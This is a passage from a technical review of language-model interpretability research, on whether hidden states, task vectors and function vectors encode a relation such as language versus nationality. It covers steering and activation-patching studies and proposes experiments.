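Swapping the states changed the output. Replacing them with zeros or randomly drawn states made the responses much less similar to the originals than swapping did, so the content of the states matters.

It is less clear that the swap transferred the task. If the state had carried the instruction to look for wrong options, a model that received it should have listed wrong options as its answer, and accuracy should have collapsed. Instead, accuracy rose slightly in both directions of the swap. The two prompts share a question, so the swap may have passed on some of the model's progress in answering it. The researchers could have tested this by swapping in a state from a differently worded prompt with the same instruction, but none of the controls does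 so, although they had two wordings of each instruction. Accuracy could also have risen simply because the two wordings agreed more often, since a question counted as correct only if both produced the right option.

A steering test without the extra token is no more specific. The researchers added or subtracted the average difference between the two instructions, one layer at a time. At layer 16 of Qwen, equally strong pushes in opposite directions cut MedQA accuracy to 24% and 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the direction switched the task, reversing it should have had the opposite effect. The result looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer at all.

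StateSwap therefore shows that changing a state that differs between the instructions changes behavior, but not that the model uses the instruction encoded there. The answer also varies more than in the French case. One instruction might call for A and the other for B, C and D, which are different outputs even though they follow from the same answer key.

### The same token in different reasoning steps

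In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared internal states at identical tokens while the model was performing different operations. They collected worked solutions to mathematical problems from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. They then used GPT-5 to divide the solutions into steps and label each step with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction, doing arithmetic or breaking a problem into parts. People checked 84 of the labels, and their majority judgement matched GPT-5's on 76% of them.

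The researchers then trained probes to recognise each operation from the hidden states. They report the probability that a step of the right kind scores higher than a step of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In Qwen3-8B, the probes averaged 0.94 over the eight operations, compared with 0.85 for a classifier based on the words in the step and 0.72 for one based only on the step's place in the solution. In Gemma4-31B, the figures were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. The probes also scored well above a baseline with random labels. According to a summary of *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the scores for individual operations in Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.927 to 0.998, and the middle layers consistently gave the best results.

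Wording alone accounts for much of this, but apparently not all. When Jeong and colleagues tested the Qwen3-8B probe only on steps that contained words typical of a different operation, it still scored 0.92. However, the text-only baselines were simple word counts, and GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading the text, so a more capable text classifier might match the probes. The comparison still supports the claim that the states reflect the meaning of a step in context and not just its vocabulary.

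To compare identical tokens, the researchers took common words that occurred in two kinds of step, such as "is", "of", "so" and "the". In Qwen3-8B, the states for these words were mixed together in the early layers, separated according to the operation in the middle and later layers, and mixed again in the last layer. The uniqueness theorem already implies that "is" will have different states after different texts. The researchers found, beyond this, that the differences line up with directions learned from other solutions, so "is" in one deduction resembles "is" in another.

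The probes for Qwen3-8B also generalized without retraining, scoring 0.94 and 0.95 on two other problem sets, one of graduate-level science questions and one of mathematics. They worked almost as well on steps that contained errors (0.96) as on correct steps from the same failed solutions (0.97). The model's states therefore reflect the operation attempted in a step even when the result is wrong.

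To trace where this information comes from, Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it. This weakened the signal for the step's operation on average. The equivalent test on passages from a Harry Potter novel, with labels such as "question" and "assertion", found no overall drop. Both tests measured only the probe's score. The researchers describe their work as mainly diagnostic and did not test whether changing the operation's direction alters what the model writes next, so the study shows that the signal generalizes but not that the model uses it.

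It also doesn't match the French question, because the researchers read the state at the same token but the word that follows can differ. "Is" in a deduction may lead to a different next word from "is" in a recalled formula, and the state may reflect that upcoming word. In the France prompts, both the last token ("is") and the next word ("French") are the same.

### What a direct test would have to show

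Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a model's hidden states for nationality and language questions about the same countries, or for any other matched pair of questions with the same answer word. Despite its title, *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) tests whether the states encode the nationality of a persona that the model adopts when it writes academic text, not whether they separate two questions.

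A convincing test of readability and generalization could use about 40 countries whose language and nationality share a word. Researchers would train a probe on half of the countries in some wordings and test it on the other half in different wordings, always at the last position and with the same final token. They would choose the layer before looking at the test countries. For each test country, the probe should give the language prompt a higher language score than the nationality prompt. With 20 test countries, a probe guessing at random would order 16 or more pairs correctly only about 0.6% of the time. The shuffled-label probe should stay near 10 out of 20, and the text-only baselines should score clearly below the real probe. Repeating the test with capitals and largest cities would help rule out that the probe responds only to the kind of answer.

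Researchers could test whether a model uses the difference between two states by subtracting the state for French nationality from the state for the language of France and adding the result to the model's state on a prompt about Brazilian nationality. In the two-coordinate example, this difference is (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2), which encodes the relation but not "French". If the model uses the difference, its output should change from "Brazilian" to "Portuguese", and from "Egyptian" to "Arabic" for the equivalent prompt about Egypt. An output of "French" or a general loss of fluency would not show this. Success would also be weak evidence if a random vector of the same length, or the difference between two wordings of the nationality question, worked equally well.

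The difference could first be tested on the ambiguous prompt "France: French; Japan: Japanese; Brazil:", because an explicit request for a nationality may be hard to override. Adding the difference should make "Portuguese" more likely, and subtracting it should make "Brazilian" more likely.

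## Vectors that carry a task without its answer

To change a model's answer from "Brazilian" to "Portuguese", a vector has to specify the relation without containing any one country's answer. In October 2023, two research groups independently reported vectors that come close to this. Each group extracted a vector from prompts of worked examples and inserted it into a prompt without examples, where it made the model perform the task on a new word.

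### Task vectors: replacing one hidden state

A language model can pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it continues with "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed that the model first compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query. Their procedure would work like this for countries and languages:

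1. Give the model examples followed by a dummy query, such as "France → French, Egypt → Arabic, Italy →".
2. Save the hidden state at the final arrow after some middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. Give the model only the real query, "Brazil →", and overwrite the state at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the vector carries the task, the model outputs "Portuguese".

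The saved state can't contain Brazil's answer, because Brazil was not in the first prompt. It might contain Italy's answer, in which case the model would output "Italian". The second prompt has no examples, so the vector is the model's only source of information about the task.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks in seven models, including GPT-J, after choosing the best layer on separate data. On average, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without either the examples or the vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

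One task, similar to the French question, was to give a person's native language, as in "Macron → French". The vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 2% to 82%, the same as when the model was given examples. But Macron's nationality is also "French", so a vector for nationality would also have produced the right answer for him.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the state at the last position can largely override the examples, even though the model can still attend to them.

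Later work found that these vectors isolate the task less well than the original account suggests. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in models trained on synthetic tasks, the vectors that arise naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. If so, the matched prompts "Egypt: Arabic; France: French" and "Egypt: Egyptian; France: French" would yield vectors that differ only in Egypt's contribution to the sum.

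### Function vectors: adding up attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of a few attention heads instead of a whole hidden state. They first collected prompts with ten examples of a task t that the model answered correctly. For each head h, they averaged what it added to the last position over all of these prompts:

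ā(h, t) = (1 / |P|) × Σ a(h, p), summed over the prompts p in P.

Each prompt asks about a different word, so the average contains little of any single answer. It still keeps what the answers have in common, such as all being languages.

The next step was to find the heads that matter. Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, which for languages would give something like "France: Arabic; Egypt: Japanese; Japan: French; Brazil:". The model can no longer infer the task from such a prompt. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over many tasks, and kept the set A of heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of its 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

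v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads h in A.

They added v(t) to the hidden state at the last position, about a third of the way up the model. Unlike a task vector, v(t) does not replace the existing state.

On prompts containing only a query, the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average hidden state instead of the selected heads' outputs raised GPT-J's accuracy to 9.5%.

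The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with text about tulips and windmills, but with the vector for capitals added, it continued with text about Amsterdam. Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector in the late layers had almost no effect, although it should still have worked there if it simply pushed the output towards certain words. They concluded that the vector triggers a computation in the middle layers.

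Later work needs less computation to find the heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies function vectors in GPT-J from how heads deviate from their predicted average behavior. This takes one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

### Could the vector just be a list of output words?

A vector averaged over many language questions might only raise the scores of language names, such as "French", "Arabic" and "Portuguese". That could be enough to produce correct answers. Chughtai and colleagues found that models add up contributions from the subject and from the relation, so Brazil might raise "Brazilian", "Portuguese" and "samba" while the vector raises every language. "Portuguese" would score highest because both raise it, and the model would appear to apply a relation even though the vector only raised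 the scores of a set of words.

When Todd and colleagues converted GPT-J's function vectors directly into vocabulary scores, some looked like lists of possible answers. The top words for the capitals vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and those for the past tense vector included "received" and "changed". But the antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the vector for translation into French gave nonsense.

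They then tested whether the words alone were enough to make a function vector work. For each task, they optimized a new vector to give the same word probabilities as the function vector. One version matched only the 100 most probable words, and another matched the entire vocabulary. If only the word probabilities matter, the new vectors should work as well as the originals. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples.

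| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For most tasks, the top 100 words were clearly not enough. The exception is capitals, the task most like languages and nationalities. There the words recovered about 70% of the function vector's accuracy, although the result varied a lot between runs. Reading the vector as a list of words is therefore harder to dismiss for facts about countries than for antonyms.

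The results for the whole vocabulary are hard to interpret. GPT-J's vocabulary has far more words than a hidden state has coordinates (4,096), so matching every probability exactly would almost completely determine the vector's direction. The rebuilt vectors may have fallen short because the match was slightly off or their length differed, rather than because the word probabilities lacked information. Otherwise, it would be odd that capitals did worse with all the words than with 100.

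Todd and colleagues also argue that a function vector can't be a fixed offset, meaning a single vector that turns any word into its answer when added to it. Their proof uses antonyms. If adding v to "hot" gives "cold", then adding v again must give "hot", so 2v = 0 and v does nothing. The proof doesn't cover countries and languages, because applying the task to a language doesn't give back the country. Fixed offsets can work for countries and capitals. Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, isolated the part of Llama 2 7B's hidden states that certain attention heads use to copy a word's meaning. Offsets found the right word about half the time at best in the full states, but in this part they did about as well as the model itself when prompted with examples. The better argument against an offset for capitals is that the function vector stops working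 in late layers.

In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (January 2026), Kang, Wu and Lu adjusted a function vector by gradient descent on a small number of word pairs, about 20 for some relations, while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. On simple tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples in the prompt from 54% to 87%.

Kang and colleagues then decoded the vectors less directly than Todd and colleagues had. They combined each vector with the model's attention output for a blank prompt, passed the result through two further layers and read off the top words. The fine-tuned vector for plurals produced "plural", which was not among the original vector's top five words. For antonyms, "opposite" moved from second to first. Kang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning favors words that name the relation over answer words.

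This is evidence against the vector being purely a list of answers, especially because the training rewarded only correct answers, not the names of relations. But the evidence is limited, because Kang and colleagues list decoded words for only three tasks, and the top five for plurals still included "bags", "rifles" and "warehouses". For antonyms and for taking a word's first letter, the vectors already decoded to words describing the task before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also finds a vector that works well, but the model might not form that vector by itself. They also trained a vector for nationality adjectives, such as Denmark to "Danish", but did not report whether it decodes to "nationality" or a list of nationalities.

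### What the two readings predict for Brazil

Suppose researchers extract one vector from language prompts and another from nationality prompts, then add each to a model's activations on the prompt "Brazil:". What they can learn from the output depends on how they made the vectors.

| How the vectors are made | Outputs if a vector is a list of words | Outputs if a vector specifies a relation |
|---|---|---|
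| From all kinds of countries, including Egypt | "Portuguese" and "Brazilian" | "Portuguese" and "Brazilian" |
| Only from countries like France and Japan, with the relation named in the prompt | The same word both times | "Portuguese" and "Brazilian" |
| Rebuilt from the top 100 words of the vectors in the first row | "Portuguese" and "Brazilian" | Little or no difference |

The first version of the experiment can't distinguish the readings. A list of languages includes "Portuguese" but not "Brazilian". A list of nationalities includes both, since people from Portugal are Portuguese, but "Brazilian" is more strongly associated with Brazil.

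In the second version, the correct answers behind the two vectors are the same, so a list of those answers would be the same too. The list reading could still hold if naming the relation brings in other words of the same kind, such as "Latin" for languages and "American" for nationalities. The third version therefore tests whether the words are sufficient.

Capitals and largest cities would be a harder test for lists, because the lists would share many cities. A vector that only promoted cities would not easily switch Brazil's answer between Brasília and São Paulo.

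### One relation, several vectors

If a function vector represented a relation abstractly, prompts for the same relation should produce nearly the same vector regardless of format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions.

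Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine close to 0) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the largest Llama model, vectors from the same prompt format had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations. Despite this high similarity, Opiełka and colleagues could tell the relations apart within each format, as in the two-coordinate example.

They also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. They compared each head's outputs on all pairs of 1,050 prompts and scored the head on how well the outputs were similar when two prompts had the same relation and dissimilar otherwise. They then summed the outputs of the best-scoring heads to form what they call a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but in any model, at most four heads were in the top 20 of both lists.

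To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of antonyms followed by two translations into French, and then a new word, such as "salty". The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 49% probability to the beginning of "salé", the French translation, and only 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors extracted from each format:

| Source of the vector | Effect of function vector | Effect of concept vector |
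|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| French examples | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The function vectors transferred both the relation and the format, while the concept vectors transferred mainly the relation. But the concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples. They seem only to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests. If so, they would suit the ambiguous prompt "France: French; Japan: Japanese; Brazil:", whose examples fit both language and nationality.

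Stating a task in words also produces a different vector from demonstrating it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In place of shuffled examples, they used uninformative text or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. But the 20 most important attention heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B.

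Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, as expected if they contain different information. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain may come from the larger size of the addition. Davidson and colleagues point out that their method found no common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

Vectors that point in different directions can also have the same effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted vectors for 12 tasks, using eight prompt wordings per task, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. When a vector worked well with its own wording, it usually worked almost as well with the others. For plurals in the Gemma models, accuracy was above 99% either way. After accounting for the task, the cosine between two vectors explained at most about an additional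 1% of the variation in how well they transferred.

Nadaf's wordings were more alike than an open question and a multiple-choice one, so this result doesn't contradict the findings of Opiełka and colleagues, though it limits what they imply. Near-orthogonal vectors rule out one fixed vector per relation, but the later layers might still run the same computation on several different vectors. For a language–nationality test, it is safest to extract both vectors from the same format, because otherwise the difference between them may reflect the format.

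### Vectors that steer but cannot be read

Nadaf made his vectors by subtracting the model's average state on prompts without examples from its average state on prompts with examples. Even vectors that led the model to the right answer more than 90% of the time gave incoherent words when converted into vocabulary scores. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vector works by promoting a list of likely answers.

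Nadaf also compared steering and reading more broadly, across 72 combinations of task and model. To test reading, he converted the model's hidden states, without the vector added, into words at every layer and checked whether the correct answer was among the top ten. He counted each method as successful if it worked in more than 10% of cases. Steering succeeded and reading failed at every layer in 10 combinations, while the reverse happened in only three. In five of those 10, a more flexible, nonlinear probe could recover the answers, so the information was present in a form that the simpler method missed.

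Two things may help explain the remaining gap. If the answer is missing even at the top layer, the model wasn't about to output it, and the vector may have caused the model to compute something new. The scoring also differed, since for most tasks Nadaf accepted a steered answer anywhere in the next five tokens, while the reading test covered only the next token.

### Tasks that can be read but not moved

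Conversely, a probe can identify a task from a state that does not control the output, which matters more directly for matched pairs. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it. A simple probe on the state at the last token of the examples always identified which of eight tasks the prompt contained. They then replaced that state with the average state from a different task. The model never switched tasks, whichever of the 28 layers they used. Replacing the state with zeros in a middle layer made no difference either, so the model didn't need it.

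Replacing the layer-8 states at all of the examples' answers at once had a much larger effect for some tasks. When Cheng and Zhang moved states from prompts for capitalizing into prompts for repeating a word, the model capitalized instead in 94% of cases. But the average over all 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7%, and tasks that depend on meaning, such as antonyms, hardly transferred to other tasks. Adding a full stop to the capitalized answers prevented transfer between two versions of the same task. Cheng and Zhang infer that the examples' states encode a template for the output, such as one word or two, rather than an abstract task. If so, replacing the states from language examples with those from nationality examples might change nothing, because the answers to both are single capitalized words.

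The title of their paper claims more than the experiment supports. They tried only the end of the examples and the first token of the query, not the last position, where Hendel and colleagues inserted their vectors. At that position, a single state did override conflicting examples.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared several token positions. Their prompts for every task marked each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". In Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, once the prompt contained one complete example, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the state at any of these formatting tokens. But for most tasks, copying the state from an earlier formatting token to the same token in a prompt without examples had almost no effect. Only the state at the colon just before the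 answer reliably transferred the task.

The probe's success could partly reflect traces of the examples' words, which Merin showed can persist in later states. Li and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks with shared vocabulary, which makes this explanation less likely. They also found that the boundary between readable and transferable states is not absolute. Copying the state at the colon after "Q" into the colon before the answer partly restored the task, so an earlier state can contain usable information that has no effect in its normal position.

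Even the state at the right token doesn't always contain the whole task. In two tasks that involved counting colors or fruits, task vectors recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy after 32 examples. When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the vector at the colon carried only the first operation, and information about the later operations appeared at the commas before their answers.

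In a test on language and nationality examples, a probe could therefore tell the two tasks apart perfectly at nearly every token, while patching at most of those tokens could still leave the model's answer for Brazil unchanged. The colon after "Brazil" is the first place to try patching, with a single-word answer so that the vector has to cover only one operation.

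## Moving the relation from one prompt to another

Function vectors are averages over many example prompts, but a hidden state from a single prompt can also change which question a model answers. Agarwal ran models on "The official language of Japan is", saved the state at the last position after a middle layer, and copied it into the last position of "The capital of France is". The models then usually answered "French".

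Neither prompt produces that word by itself. The donor produces "Japanese" and the receiver produces "Paris", so the model must have combined the donor's relation with the receiver's subject. The output would have been "Japanese" if the copied state had already fixed the donor's answer, or "Paris" if nothing in the copied state had affected later layers.

This fits the three-stage account of recall, in which the relation reaches the last position before the answer does. After the patch, attention heads in higher layers extract a language instead of a capital from the states at "France". The higher layers could still have picked up the original relation from the word "capital", which remains in the receiver, but in most cases the answer did not return to "Paris".

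### When the relation and the subject take control

Agarwal tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight families of prompts. Two families cover the capitals and languages of 33 countries. The other six cover past tenses, present participles, plurals, comparatives, opposites and chemical symbols, all in the form "The past tense of walk is".

He began by changing one part of the prompt at a time. To move the relation, he patched language(France) into capital(France) and counted "French" as a success. To move the subject, he patched capital(Japan) into capital(France) and counted "Tokyo". He tested every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the success rate was above 40% both there and at the next tested layer. In all four models, the relation's onset came 10 to 16 layers before the subject's, a gap of 31 to 44% of the model's depth.

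When both prompts are about France, "French" is also the donor prompt's answer, so a success could come from moving the relation or from copying the answer. Agarwal therefore repeated the test with donor prompts about a different subject, as in the Japan example. The last two columns show the results at the layer where the relation moved most often.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Relation moved | Answer copied |
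|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 82% (layer 14) | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 79% (layer 14) | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 81% (layer 26) | 0% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 86% (layer 20) | 11% |

In higher layers, copying dominated, and the same kind of patch produced "Japanese". This change came within two layers of the subject's onset in every model. Agarwal presents this competition between relation and subject as a separate experiment, but his example again patches language(Japan) into capital(France). The two experiments peak at the same layers, but this is weak confirmation because they seem to measure nearly the same thing.

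In the control experiments, random vectors produced either of the two expected answers in at most 0.8% of cases, and copying a prompt's own state back into it left the output unchanged at least 99% of the time. States copied from unrelated donor prompts produced the donor's own answer in 92 to 97% of cases in the highest layers, where the state at the last position nearly determines the next word regardless of the receiving prompt's question. But they produced the answer expected from a moved relation in at most 3% of cases, so the middle-layer effect depends on the donor's question.

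The size of the gap depends heavily on the 40% threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, or 14 to 28% of the depth. Nearly all of this change comes from the relation. Its onset moves by 8 to 10 layers as the threshold rises from 20 to 50%, while the subject's moves by at most two. The relation therefore gains control gradually, while the subject gains it rather suddenly. The relation's onset came before the subject's at all four thresholds in all four models.

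Steering gave similar results. When Agarwal added vectors for a change of subject, they produced the intended answer in only 1 to 25% of cases in the middle layers, but in 43 to 95% in late layers. Vectors for a change of relation still worked in 41 to 76% of cases in late layers. The model can therefore still respond to a change of relation there, although copying a whole state from another prompt also copies that prompt's answer.

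### The subject's own position

For 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation, Agarwal also patched the state at the subject's own position, for example by copying the state at "Japan" over the one at "France". In early and middle layers, this produced the donor prompt's answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while patching the last position did so in about 2%. In late layers, patching the last position worked in 88 to 97% of cases and patching the subject in 2 to 4%. The late onset therefore doesn't mean that the model is slow to process the subject.

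Agarwal concludes that information about the subject is available early and reaches the last position late. The early availability is less surprising than it sounds, because before the first layer the state at "Japan" contains little more than the word itself, and copying it amounts to typing "Japan" in place of "France". Success in the lowest layers therefore shows only that the model can still work out "Tokyo". The layer at which the patch stops working is more interesting, because by then the last position has already received the relevant information from the subject.

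The layer-freezing test by Hochman and colleagues is better evidence that the answer itself is ready early, by about layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B. Agarwal's subject onset in the closely related Llama-3-8B is layer 20. If the two models behave alike, the answer to a typical question could be extracted from the subject's state for about 15 layers before it controls the output.

In the middle layers, the last position holds the relation but not yet an answer that controls the output. If the states there for France's language and France's nationality are already alike, the shared word "French" is unlikely to be the reason, because the model has hardly begun to bring it to that position. Any similarity caused by the shared answer should appear in later layers.

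### Earlier transplants and exceptions to the order

Wang, Whyte and Xu moved relations this way before Agarwal did. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), they copied last-position states between prompts in Mistral-7B, varying the highest layer they replaced. When that layer was between 9 and 17, the model gave the language of the receiver's country in 85.5% of cases and the donor's answer in 4.1%. When it was between 18 and 32, the figures were 2.6% and 97.5%. The other nine relations they moved, including capitals, currencies and athletes' sports, followed the same pattern.

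Some of their receiver prompts were about a singer's nationality, but nationality was not one of the ten relations they moved. They also inserted the extracted states into prompts that contained only a subject, such as "Given France,". For most relations, the model was about as accurate as when the prompt stated the relation in full. The exceptions included companies' chief executives and stars' constellations.

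Wang and Xu instead changed the relation at the words that name it, replacing the states there in the lowest layers with average states from prompts about another relation. The output changed to the new relation's answer in 92 to 95% of cases, and whether the relation came before or after the subject made little difference. As with patches at the subject's position, though, patching layers this low is close to rewriting the prompt.

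Two findings by Wang and colleagues complicate Agarwal's ordering, and the first concerns word order. They added noise to either the subject or the relation, then restored the last-position states one at a time to see which brought back the answer. In prompts that named the subject first, restoring a state at about layers 4 to 15 of Mistral undid damage to the relation but not to the subject. When the relation came first, as it does in all of Agarwal's prompts, it still took effect at earlier layers than the subject, but the gap was much less clear. Agarwal's wide gap may therefore reflect his method or his choice of models, and his data don't show how it would change if the subject came first.

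Wang and colleagues found that for past tenses and comparatives, the subject affected the last position from the first layer, before the relation did. They suspect that a grammatical rule needs less processing of the word's meaning. Agarwal's onsets are averages over families that include past tenses and comparatives, so they don't show whether the relation comes first in each family.

A model may answer a nationality question by word formation alone, turning "France" into "French", but it has to recall the official language of Brazil. So the layers at which the language relation can be moved from one prompt to another may not work for the nationality relation.

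Agarwal lists further limits. He used fill-in-the-blank prompts, scored only the first token of the answer, and did not identify the components that bring the subject's information to the last position. He expects the layer numbers to vary between models and makes a claim only about their order.

### A worked design for language and nationality

Agarwal's prompts include no nationality family, so the following experiment is a proposal. In the opening example, copying a state from language(Japan) into capital(France) changes the answer to "French". The copied state might specify the language relation or something looser, such as the adjective for a country. A state from nationality(Japan) could plausibly give "French" too. The rates in the table above combine all subjects, so they can't separate these possibilities.

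A receiver about French nationality would hide a moved relation, as the first row below shows, so the other receivers are about Brazil.

| Donor | Receiver | Patch has no effect | Relation moves | Answer is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language(Japan) | nationality(France) | French | French | Japanese |
| language(Japan) | nationality(Brazil) | Brazilian | Portuguese | Japanese |
| nationality(Japan) | nationality(Brazil) | Brazilian | Brazilian | Japanese |
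| language(Japan) | capital(Brazil) | Brasília | Portuguese | Japanese |
| nationality(Japan) | capital(Brazil) | Brasília | Brazilian | Japanese |

The second and third rows show the paired test described earlier, with Japan instead of France as the donor's subject. Only the donor prompt about language should change the answer from "Brazilian" to "Portuguese".

The capital receiver in the last two rows is even better because the three possible outputs are all different. The patch also doesn't have to override a nationality question with a closely related one. Egypt would be safer than Brazil when only the first token counts, since "Brasília" and "Brazilian" could begin with the same token, while "Cairo", "Arabic" and "Egyptian" don't.

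Researchers would keep only countries for which the model answers all three questions correctly, and use prompts that all end in the country's name and "is". In Llama-3-8B, they could start with layer 14, where Agarwal's relations moved best, but they would have reason to test every layer because the model may use a grammatical shortcut for nationality. A second nationality donor prompt, worded differently, would show how much of the effect comes from the phrasing. Because many patches would share a country, researchers should calculate statistical uncertainty from the number of countries, not the number of patches.

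If both donors change the model's answer to capital(Brazil) to "Brazilian", the middle-layer state would seem to specify a relation too broad to separate language from nationality. The model would then have to reach "Portuguese" on an ordinary language question some other way, for example by reading the word "language" again in a later layer. If neither donor has any effect, the result means little unless a patch that works in Agarwal's data, such as language(Japan) into capital(France), also works in the same run.

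Success would still not rule out the word-list explanation, which also applies to function vectors. Capitals and largest cities would again be the harder test of that explanation.

### Prompts in two languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) had already found a relation that takes effect before the answer. They also varied a third element, the language of the prompt. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the same basic design as the models above, and mT5, which processes the input with one stack of layers (the encoder) and generates the output with another (the decoder). The donor prompt was always in English, and every prompt asked for a fact that the model could give correctly.

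Their first test used two English prompts with different relations and subjects, as Agarwal later did. With "The capital of France is" as the donor and "The language spoken in Germany is" as the receiver, the output "Berlin" indicates that the relation moved, while "Paris" indicates that the answer was copied. Outputs like "Berlin" were most common when the patch was in the middle layers. Outputs like "Paris" replaced them in later layers, at about the layers where the model normally extracts its answer.

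The next test used a receiver in another language with the same relation but a different subject, such as "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is). Without the patch, the model would answer "Berlín". In EuroLLM, the patch made the model give the receiver's answer in English, "Berlin", in 11.5 to 75.7% of examples, depending on the receiver's language. The last position can therefore specify that the answer is a capital named in English at a layer where it doesn't yet specify which capital.

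In a third test, the two prompts had the same subject but differed in relation and language. When "France's capital is" is patched into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is), the output "París" means that the patch changed the question but not the output language. EuroLLM gave such answers in 42 to 71% of examples when the receiving prompts were in six of the languages, but in only 4% when they were in Vietnamese. For XGLM, the range was 9 to 65%. Patches that produced these answers were in lower layers than patches that switched the output to English, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the last position receives the relation first, then the output language, then the answer.

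The donor's answer is also Paris, so the patch might have produced "París" by copying a language-independent concept of Paris, which the receiver then expressed in Spanish. In the second test, copying that concept would have made the model answer a Spanish question about Germany with "París", but such outputs appeared in no more than 9% of examples for any language in either model. The patch therefore more likely moved the relation, which the model then applied to France.

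The relation also seems to be largely independent of the prompt's language. When the donor and receiver prompts involved the same relation, such as "capital", in different languages, patching the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM barely lowered the probability of the correct answer in the receiver's language. For some languages, patching raised that probability.

mT5 did not show separate stages. Outputs like "París" appeared in at most 6% of its examples, and the relation and the output language seemed to arrive at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this follows from the model's design. The decoder has the finished states of the encoder available at every layer, so it has no need to collect different pieces of information at different depths. The order in Agarwal's models may likewise come from how they process text, and not from anything about facts as such.

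Patching between languages would also make France a useful test case, though this too is a proposal. Korean has different words for the French language (*peurangseueo*) and a French person (*peurangseuin*). Researchers could save the states for the English questions about France's language and nationality, which both lead to "French", and copy them into a Korean question about France's capital. At layers where the states carry the relation but not yet the output language, the model should answer in Korean, with a different word for each relation. Korean is a reasonable choice because EuroLLM gave the expected output for it in 71% of the third test's 98 examples, though that is a small sample. Both words begin with the Korean name for France, so the researchers would have to score the whole word.

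### Separating the requested country from its continent

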